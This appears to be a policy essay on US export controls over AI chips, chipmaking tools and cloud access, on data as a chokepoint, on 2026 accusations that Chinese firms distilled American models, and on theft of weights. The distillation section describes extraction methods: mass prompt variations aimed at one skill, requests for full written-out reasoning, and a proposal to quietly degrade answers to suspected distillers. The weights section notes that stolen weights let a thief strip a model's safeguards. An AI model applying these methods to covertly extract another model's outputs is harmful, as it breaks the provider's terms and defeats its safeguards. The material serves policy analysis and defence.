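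Banning the servicing of chipmaking machines would make a rival lose existing capacity faster, whereas banning sales of new machines only stops it from adding more. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, explains that chipmakers rely on ASML's engineers to avoid interruptions and to improve the machines they have. If a factory's machines normally lost 10 percent of their capacity a year, and would lose 30 percent without outside repairs and software updates, then with no new machines, 100 units of capacity would fall to 49 after two years instead of 81. The 30 percent is invented, and Chinese technicians would presumably learn to do some of the work themselves. But restricting servicing is the only way to make an equipment restriction work within a year or two.

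Chipmaking equipment is rarely smuggled because the machines are enormous. A bigger problem is that Chinese factories can buy it from suppliers in countries with looser rules. The Match Act is meant to prevent this. The Senate version gives American diplomats 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, to persuade allies to adopt comparable restrictions. If they fail and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department must impose controls on foreign manufacturers. A law signed in December 2026 might therefore not affect ASML or Japan's Tokyo Electron until May 2027, or August with the extension.

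That version required licences for servicing machines at designated Chinese factories and directed officials to refuse them. Eastland reports that negotiators have since softened this, so companies will need American permission but will not face an outright ban. How strict the servicing control is will then depend on how often officials grant permission.

The Dutch government wants to stop the bill. China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument is stronger here than for most products, because machines take so long to replace that a Chinese supplier would be assured of customers for years. The argument is weaker for extreme ultraviolet machines, which China has already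 had strong reason to copy since 2019.

### Memory and fabrication

Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Every new AI chip needs it, so a shortage affects chip production as soon as stocks run out, rather than only once factories age. BIS added a control on this memory in December 2024, as part of a package of rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the package as aimed at delaying Chinese AI and impairing China's own semiconductor industry. The package also extended the "foreign direct product" rules, which apply American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, even if they never pass through the United States.

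In 2026, almost two years after the memory ban, Huawei, China's leading chip designer, still used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Buchanan's regret that the United States did not restrict memory sooner is understandable, since a buyer who expects a ban can stock up. But Huawei's reliance on stockpiles also suggests that the shortage is still to come. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

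Restricting memory looks like a good compromise between restricting chips, which takes effect quickly, and restricting manufacturing equipment, which has few suppliers. However, memory controls leave a large gap because they hold back only the chips China makes itself. Nvidia processors arrive with their memory already attached.

At the fabrication stage, the worry is that a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips could design its own and have TSMC make them, through a front company if necessary. TSMC sees only a layout file and a customer's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out how factories and packaging companies should check their customers. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS approves or authorises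 the designer, or they can show otherwise in one of several permitted ways.

The November 2026 rule narrowed those ways. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's note, says that designers from many countries, notably Israel, can no longer count as "authorised" and will face immediate disruption to their business unless they already have approval. So part of the burden falls on designers in friendly countries. The restriction should work within months, because each new order needs a factory and TSMC's dominance leaves rejected customers few alternatives.

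### Finished chips

Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, and IAPS notes that Google, its main competitor in chip design, rents out its chips instead of selling them. A ban on finished chips affects the next cluster a laboratory builds. China could replace the banned chips only with weaker domestic ones, which also have poorer software. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes that software as buggy and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

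AI chips have few sellers but a great many buyers and resellers, some of whom divert chips to China. CNAS (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents (the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s) for the whole period to the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

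The median comes from a model, but indictments and press investigations provide some documentary support for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents of the total. Nobody knows China's overall total precisely either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips China has obtained by any route, and a companion article works backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use.

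Trade statistics provide a separate check on Epoch AI's estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade through public records, found Chinese universities and research institutes paying $1.7 million for 56 restricted Nvidia chips, about $30,000 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 107,000 chips, or fewer if it also had to cover the rest of the servers. If the chips were similar to H100s, this route could explain no more than about a sixth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Either the other chips came by other routes or the median is too high.

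Enforcement by a transit country can help. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent. Some of the trade may have moved to other countries.

Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are mainly for gaming and design, and their performance falls just below the legal limit. Customs officers cannot stop these purchases because they are legal. Any rule that defines a restricted chip by its performance encourages buyers to look for the best chip just under the limit, and lowering the limit restricts more ordinary products.

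The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or confirm that they are still in the buyer's inventory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since announced it will require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report where its processors are. This weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, although chips are easier to track when a customer has agreed to run the software than when a smuggler wants to disable it.

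### Remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them abroad. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service, not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to 80,000 Hours, Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet might have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to take the finished model home.

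Companies that rent computing power do not need to smuggle or stockpile chips, and they can start as soon as a data centre has room. Supply is also more scattered than at any other stage, since any data centre with enough chips can offer it. According to Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, suggests that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's domestic capacity, or about 38 percent of the total. Cloud providers do not report how much China rents, so neither estimate is firm.

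In the stock example, a rival whose inflow is halved owns 138 units after two years, compared with 195 without controls. If rented chips make up a quarter of its total, it can use 138 ÷ 0.75 = 184 units. If they make up a third, it can use 207. The comparison assumes that a rival free to buy chips would not rent any, which is too simple, but renting can clearly undo most of the effect of a control on purchases alone.

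The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and Morrison Foerster confirms that it was published on 19 November. An Associated Press story carried by ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), reported instead that the rule took effect immediately. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

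The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), whether in one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Those already doing so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Officials decide each case individually rather than banning all such exports.

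The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. If each of the Malaysian servers held eight H100s, the usual number, together they would have held 2,400 chips, well over the limit.

A cluster at the limit can perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second with 16-bit numbers (12 million trillion ÷ 16). If training uses 40 percent of that, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, would take more than ten years. But 750 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold about 21 copies of Kimi K3, and a Chinese company could rent that many chips from each of several unlinked data centres to answer customers' questions. The rule therefore limits frontier training much more than deployment, although the official text mentions both.

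The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Exports to about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt for the five new countries if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company that meets them can keep bringing chips into Malaysia without a licence, but the control on data centres still applies if it rents large clusters to Chinese customers.

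One weakness of the control is that it does not cover "commercial recommender systems", which choose what shoppers or social media users see. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so officials will have to find out what a customer is using a cluster for. Another weakness is that the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a front company can hide its Chinese parent.

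The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export law, apparently because it thought it lacked the power. The House passed the bill, but it had not become law. In its announcement, BIS said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access, and passing it might settle the question of authority.

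### Selling chips to keep a rival dependent

In January 2026, BIS changed its rules to carry out the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and chips that passed through the United States on their way to China faced a 25 percent tariff.

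The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, but most of the chips did not arrive. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. This figure covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, not just the H200, as some news reports wrongly said. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said shipments had stopped but gave no reason. The Chinese government had already restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were still in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved their import.

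At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000 chips, which roughly fits the reported deliveries but is far below 600,000. Unless the reported number is wrong, most of the chips in Hong Kong therefore cannot have been part of that quarter's sales. Since an H200 has about the same processing performance as an H100, the stored chips would have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If these figures are right, a decision by the Chinese government kept more computing power out of China than most American enforcement could.

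Those who favour selling say that the United States benefits when other countries build their AI on American technology. A country's choice of chips influences which software and services it adopts, and switching later is expensive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in an April 2026 interview that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. On this view, foreign sales pay for research, and a ban gives those sales to Huawei.

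In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares chip controls to the satellite export rules he voted for in 1998. Those rules treated commercial satellites like missiles, and followed reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He thinks chip controls are having the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

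Supporters of denying chips to China first point to the amount of computing power at stake. The Hudson Institute argues that frontier AI rewards scale and that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Selling American chips to China therefore gives it hardware it cannot yet make itself, and leaves fewer chips for other buyers. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet customer demand in 2026 or 2027, so a chip withheld from China will probably go to an American company.

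The argument from revenue looks weak for now. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. The rule on remote access could cost more. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that Nvidia would lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. That would be roughly a tenth of Nvidia's sales at their current rate. Kress expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips. She is likely to be right while the shortage lasts, but the argument from revenue would be much stronger if demand fell.

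The satellite comparison only partly fits. Foreign satellite makers could do without American parts fairly soon, while Huawei still produces only a few percent as much total computing power as Nvidia, though its shipments are growing. Huawei's share might rise later, so the comparison is a better warning about the 2030s than about the next two years.

The evidence is mixed on whether selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Most large Chinese technology companies still train their main models with CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes it hard for them to switch. But DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's chips as the main platform for its next model, and Beijing kept out H200s that Chinese companies wanted. Selling chips can keep China dependent only if China is willing to buy them. Supporters of selling can answer that earlier controls made China wary, much as foreign customers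 in the 1980s came to regard the United States as an unreliable supplier. They may be right, but if so, a new offer to sell will not easily restore trust.

The threat of a cut-off gives the United States some leverage over a dependent rival, but the rival keeps the chips it has already bought and loses only future growth. In the stock example, a rival that buys freely for two years has 195 units. If the United States then cuts it off, it still has about 176 a year later, compared with 73 if the United States had refused to sell from the start.

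Renting chips to China would give the United States better leverage than selling them, since it could withdraw access to chips already in use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists this among the arguments for leaving cloud access unregulated, along with preserving market share and letting the American government see what Chinese companies are doing. But a provider cannot take back a model once the customer has trained and downloaded it, so the leverage is much greater over companies that rent chips to serve users than over those that rent them to train models. A government that wanted China to depend on American chips would therefore do better to rent out computing power in small amounts than to sell processors. The November rule allows such rentals below its limit of about 750 chips.

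## Data and the copying of model outputs

A laboratory that is short of chips can save some computing power by training on the answers of another company's stronger model. Those answers are data, as are web pages, medical records and photographs of warships, but the ways of controlling them have little in common. A government that gives all data a single rank will therefore misjudge the priority of some of it.

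### Five kinds of data

| Kind of data | Can a government deny it to a rival? | Can the owner protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | No | No |
| Licensed and personal data | Partly, but brokers sell much of it | Yes, if one institution holds it |
| Military and sensor data | Yes, for what its own sensors record | Yes, on closed networks |
| Expert-written training tasks | Only for a while, since a rival can hire its own experts | Yes, but suppliers are a weak point |
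| Outputs of other models | Partly, by limiting service | Only until an answer goes out |

Every large developer already has a copy of most public web text. A website can block programs from collecting its text in future, but it cannot take back the text already collected.

Personal data varies more in how easily it can be replaced or protected. In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, the blogger guywj separates data that another country could create, such as factory sensor readings, from data that it could not. The United States has no national health service, so it cannot produce an equivalent of the records held by Britain's. Labels also add value because they contain some of the knowledge of the experts who write them. Consumer records are much harder to protect. According to an article in American Affairs, a foreign spy has little reason to steal what anyone can buy cheaply from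 data brokers, so guarding one database achieves little while brokers sell similar records.

Goldman and Grossman, in *From Data to Victory*, argue that large, varied datasets and better models have made analysis the critical element in military operations. A navy can keep its own radar recordings off public networks, but other people can still photograph its ships, as the Zhousidun images of American destroyers show. Militaries also need more than a large stock of data, and *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of a report on military AI, gives more weight to collecting, cleaning and labelling data for a particular job, and to how well a military organises that work.

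Expert-written tasks include problems with solutions, examples of good answers, and judgements about which of two answers is better. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes an April 2026 breach at Mercor, which supplies such data to leading American developers. Hackers took four terabytes, and Toner, who heads CSET, thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models. A developer with excellent security can still lose data through a supplier, and one breach at a shared supplier may expose several developers.

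Model outputs are unusual because the company that owns them also sells them, so it would have to stop serving customers to keep every answer from its competitors.

### Buchanan's judgement, six years later

In 2020 Buchanan, then at CSET, complained that policymakers neglected compute. He noted how often people compared data to oil, and he thought that China did well in both data and algorithms. He thought both mattered, but wrote that they "mean little without the compute to back them up". The United States and its allies dominated chipmaking, so compute was where they had leverage.

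Ryseff (2020) took the opposite view the same year in *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*. He thought data had replaced elite researchers and faster computers as the key to using AI well. He reported that Chinese experts expected their country's large population and lax privacy rules to give it a lasting advantage in collecting the best data.

Buchanan seems to have been right about data in bulk. China had a large population and lax rules, yet American companies and officials now accuse its leading developers of going to great trouble to collect answers from American models. Newer training methods also let a developer turn compute into data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and a checking program identifies the attempts that work. If the model succeeds once in 50 attempts, each worked solution takes about 50 attempts' worth of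 computing, and a developer with ten times the compute can produce ten times as many solutions. Someone still has to supply the problems and a reliable way to check the answers.

However, carefully chosen data has become more important. Toner describes finding or creating datasets that improve a model as a major part of cutting-edge research, and suppliers like Mercor exist because developers will pay for such datasets. Buchanan's essay did not distinguish between kinds of data or anticipate this market. His judgement remains good advice about what to deny a rival, which can write or buy more training problems far more easily than it can make advanced chips. It is less useful to a company deciding what to guard, or to a navy that needs pictures of particular ships.

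### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for recognising images and speech. The student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible answer. If the teacher rates a picture 90 percent likely to be a dog, 9 percent a wolf and 1 percent a cat, the student learns more than it would from the word "dog" alone. Users of online chatbots usually get only text, so developers now mostly use distillation to create training data. American companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models.

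A developer that wants to copy another model's outputs starts by writing questions in an area where its own model is weak, often with a program that produces thousands of variations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example prompt that asks Claude, the company's model, to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request looks ordinary, but a set of tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same skill looks unusual.

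The developer then collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. A student model learns little from a bare "17" in reply to a mathematics problem, but ten lines of working may contain a method it can reuse on other problems. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers that were already complete.

Filtering removes mistakes and duplicates. Suppose the teacher answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and an automatic check passes every correct answer and rejects 18 of the 20 wrong ones. The developer then trains the student on 80 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so about 98 percent of the training data is correct, compared with 80 percent of the teacher's original answers. But filtering cannot supply a solution to a problem the teacher never solves.

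In the last step, the student predicts each collected answer one token at a time, and the training program adjusts its weights to make the right tokens more probable. The program tries to reduce the average error

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p_t,

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the probability that the student gave to token t after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. A token that the student thought 20 percent likely adds 1.61 to the sum. If training raises that probability to 80 percent, the token adds only 0.22. Pretraining uses the same calculation on general text.

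A developer can also use a teacher model without copying its answers. Anthropic says some of the requests it detected were for tasks to use in reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. The student model then learns from its own attempts, which takes more of the developer's computing power than copying does.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation experiment. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, they selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model designed for step-by-step reasoning, and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even at 5,000 tokens per example, the set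 would total only about 54 million tokens. The experiment was therefore cheap, but Alibaba had already done the expensive part by pretraining Qwen. The article gives no test scores to indicate how well the distillation worked.

Distillation can transfer skills that are visible in answers, such as solving mathematics problems, writing code or using a particular language. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used plans generated by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems.

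Distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to questions, does not transfer the teacher's weights, architecture or training methods, and the student may lack skills that the questions did not cover. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that distilled products can appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, benchmark scores may overstate how much of the teacher's ability the student has acquired. Anthropic adds that a student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, which is plausible because a developer who wants useful answers has no reason to collect refusals.

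The Shanghai researchers cautioned that developers who rely too much on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). But distilling US models does not rule out getting ahead of them, because Chinese developers do more than copy. Copying alone will not produce a skill that no teacher has, but a developer can learn from several teachers, each strong in a different area, and then improve the student with reinforcement learning on its own chips.

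### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. It also accused Alibaba in June. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, compiled the figures in an October report and its web companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

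| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Skills reportedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |

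SCSP did not count these exchanges itself, and it warns that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and account details, and in some cases from what other companies had seen. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's activity before the model in question came out, and could compare the timing of the requests with MiniMax's published product plans. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

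If the average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the four totals would come to about 45 billion tokens, which is plenty for fine-tuning but only a small percentage of what pretraining takes.

In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that six Chinese companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI, have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it. The agencies and SCSP also say that the companies used intermediaries to get around restrictions on who may use American models.

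For each company, the agencies list the American models and skills that it allegedly copied, but give no logs or other data that would let a reader check the list. Intelligence agencies may well have evidence that they cannot publish. Some of the dates, however, don't fit. DeepSeek supposedly distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models or mixed up two periods, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the details.

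They also have weaker evidence that distillation is the core of the companies' work than that it happened. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can put a lot of effort into something that contributes only modestly to the result. For example, they say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, as Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* notes. Answers from Fable 5 can therefore have affected only the last few weeks of training.

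The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data that DeepSeek obtained from American models. DeepSeek probably paid little for the models' answers. At 2,000 tokens each and ten cents per thousand tokens, the 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have cost $30,000. The larger omission is the money American companies had spent developing the models.

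For the investigation that described the Shanghai experiment, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industry, with companies writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data. This is the best evidence that the practice is common, because it comes from people describing their own work. It is much weaker evidence about the flagship models of the companies that Washington accuses, since many of the documents concern smaller models for particular tasks. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, but they do not instruct anyone to distil American models, so they do not support a charge that Beijing ordered the copying.

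In August, Reuters had published a separate review of more than 80 papers and patents. Reuters found that several institutions with military links had been collecting American models' outputs to train their own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

This evidence establishes fairly well that Chinese developers distil American models, but not how much of their progress depends on it. A delay at Z.AI is a small clue. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, and that one unnamed source blamed this partly on better American safeguards against distillation. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvement came from distillation and credits changes to the model's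 architecture.

### The Chinese reply

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless. It said that distillation is "a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones, and that the accusations reflected American "anxiety and double standards". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that the ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique by which models learn from one another. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. An American official told Reuters that, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments.

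The ministry is right about the technique. Toner and Anthropic both call distillation legitimate in general, and American companies learn from Chinese models too. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, says that Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of training data.

The dispute is mainly about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. A company that publishes its weights has chosen to let others use the model, although its licence may set conditions. Breaking a supplier's terms is not automatically theft. Toner calls this a breach of contract, and says only that recreating a competitor's training data could potentially count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. Chinese developers seem unsure of the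 boundary, since some have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins.

According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Kratsios memo is an attempt to keep access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. That may well be one of the memo's aims, but it doesn't affect whether the copying took place.

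### What limits on outputs achieve, and what they cost

Access to a strong model's outputs can make up for part of a chip shortage. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, because the developer can keep the answer and train on it many times. Suppose, using invented figures, that a laboratory spends 30 percent of its training compute on post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, and that distillation saves half of this. The laboratory then needs only 85 percent as much compute, which is like having 18 percent more chips (1 ÷ 0.85). If export controls have halved its computing power, distillation raises the effective amount from 50 to 59 percent of the original. Even if post-training needed no compute, the effective amount would rise to only 71 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.7). The calculation leaves out savings on experts'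 wages and failed experiments, but it shows why distillation alone is unlikely to make up for a large cut in chips.

Anthropic makes a similar argument for chip controls, since distillation at scale also takes advanced chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan said that measures against distillation would probably have an effect sooner than limits on rented computing power, because they interfere with the post-training of intermediate releases. He expected the limits on computing power to do more damage to the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

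A developer that loses access to another company's models keeps the answers it has already collected, but it can't collect answers from newer, better models. Chinese companies seem to care about access to these newer models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

Limits on distillation are less effective when a rival can distil a different model instead. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Monitoring customers cannot prevent distillation from such a model. For hosted models, every company with a comparable model would have to apply similar limits, much as every ally with chipmaking equipment has to join an export control.

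The main drawback of screening for distillers is the harm to ordinary customers, because any search for rare misuse among many legitimate users will make mistakes. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to distillers. A system that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the rest will flag 95 distillers and about 1,000 innocent customers. If the provider closes all the flagged accounts, more than ten legitimate customers lose access for each distiller. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. The 1,000 innocent customers would then get worse answers without knowing it, which could be harmful if they were using the model for engineering or medicine.

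Some safeguards affect all users. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Researchers presumably lose a useful tool too, since they can no longer change one earlier message and see how the answer differs. Academic researchers also distil commercial models in their normal work, and developers have generally accepted this if the result does not compete with their own products.

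Governments could punish companies that copy model outputs instead of restricting the service. In July, Bessent threatened to sanction such companies and add them to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. Zhou reports that the United States had not added any company to the list for distillation by mid-October. Punishing the companies would spare ordinary customers the burden of restrictions, but officials would need better public evidence than the September advisory to persuade allies to join in.

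Limits on outputs are therefore a useful supplement to chip controls, but a poor replacement for them, for a government that wants to slow a rival's most advanced training. They matter less to a developer than preventing the theft of weights, which would give a competitor the whole model. Toner warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could take resources away from countering other threats. She would rather companies share information about attackers and get better at detecting every kind of misuse, since the same monitoring can also reveal customers using a model to plan cyberattacks.

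## Model weights and algorithmic secrets

Besides stealing weights, a competitor can steal a developer's unpublished methods and use them to train its own models. Methods are harder to guard than weights because researchers need to know them to do their jobs.

### What a thief gets, and what is still missing

Weights attract thieves because one file holds the result of an entire training budget, including the failed experiments that came before the final run. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Security Priorities* that these files now represent billions of dollars of research and development. A thief can fine-tune the model for new purposes and remove its safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its AI, gives the loss of safeguards as the reason for guarding dangerous models' weights.

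Serving a stolen model to many people still takes a lot of chips. One copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 fills about 35 chips. If each copy could answer 200 people at once, a hypothetical figure, serving a million people at once would take 5,000 copies and 175,000 chips. Stolen weights therefore do not solve a large company's chip shortage, although a criminal gang that wants help with hacking needs only one copy.

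The thief also lacks the software around the model, such as the tools that let it search files, run programs and check its own work. Google expects that when AI greatly speeds up AI research, it will do so through models built into a company's working systems rather than through the model alone, and concludes that the weights by themselves matter somewhat less. But a competent engineering team could rebuild much of this software for far less than the cost of training the model.

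The ability to build the next model is the hardest thing for a thief to replace. A stolen weights file does not include the training data or code, and it reveals only some of the methods. The thief can keep improving the stolen model, but when the victim trains a better one, the thief has to steal again or catch up on its own.

### How long a theft stays useful

A stolen model can advance a thief by at most the victim's lead. If the thief would have matched the model on its own in 12 months, the theft puts it 12 months ahead of where it would have been at first, six months ahead after half a year, and no further ahead after a year. This does not hold if the thief uses the stolen model to speed up its own research or to write training data.

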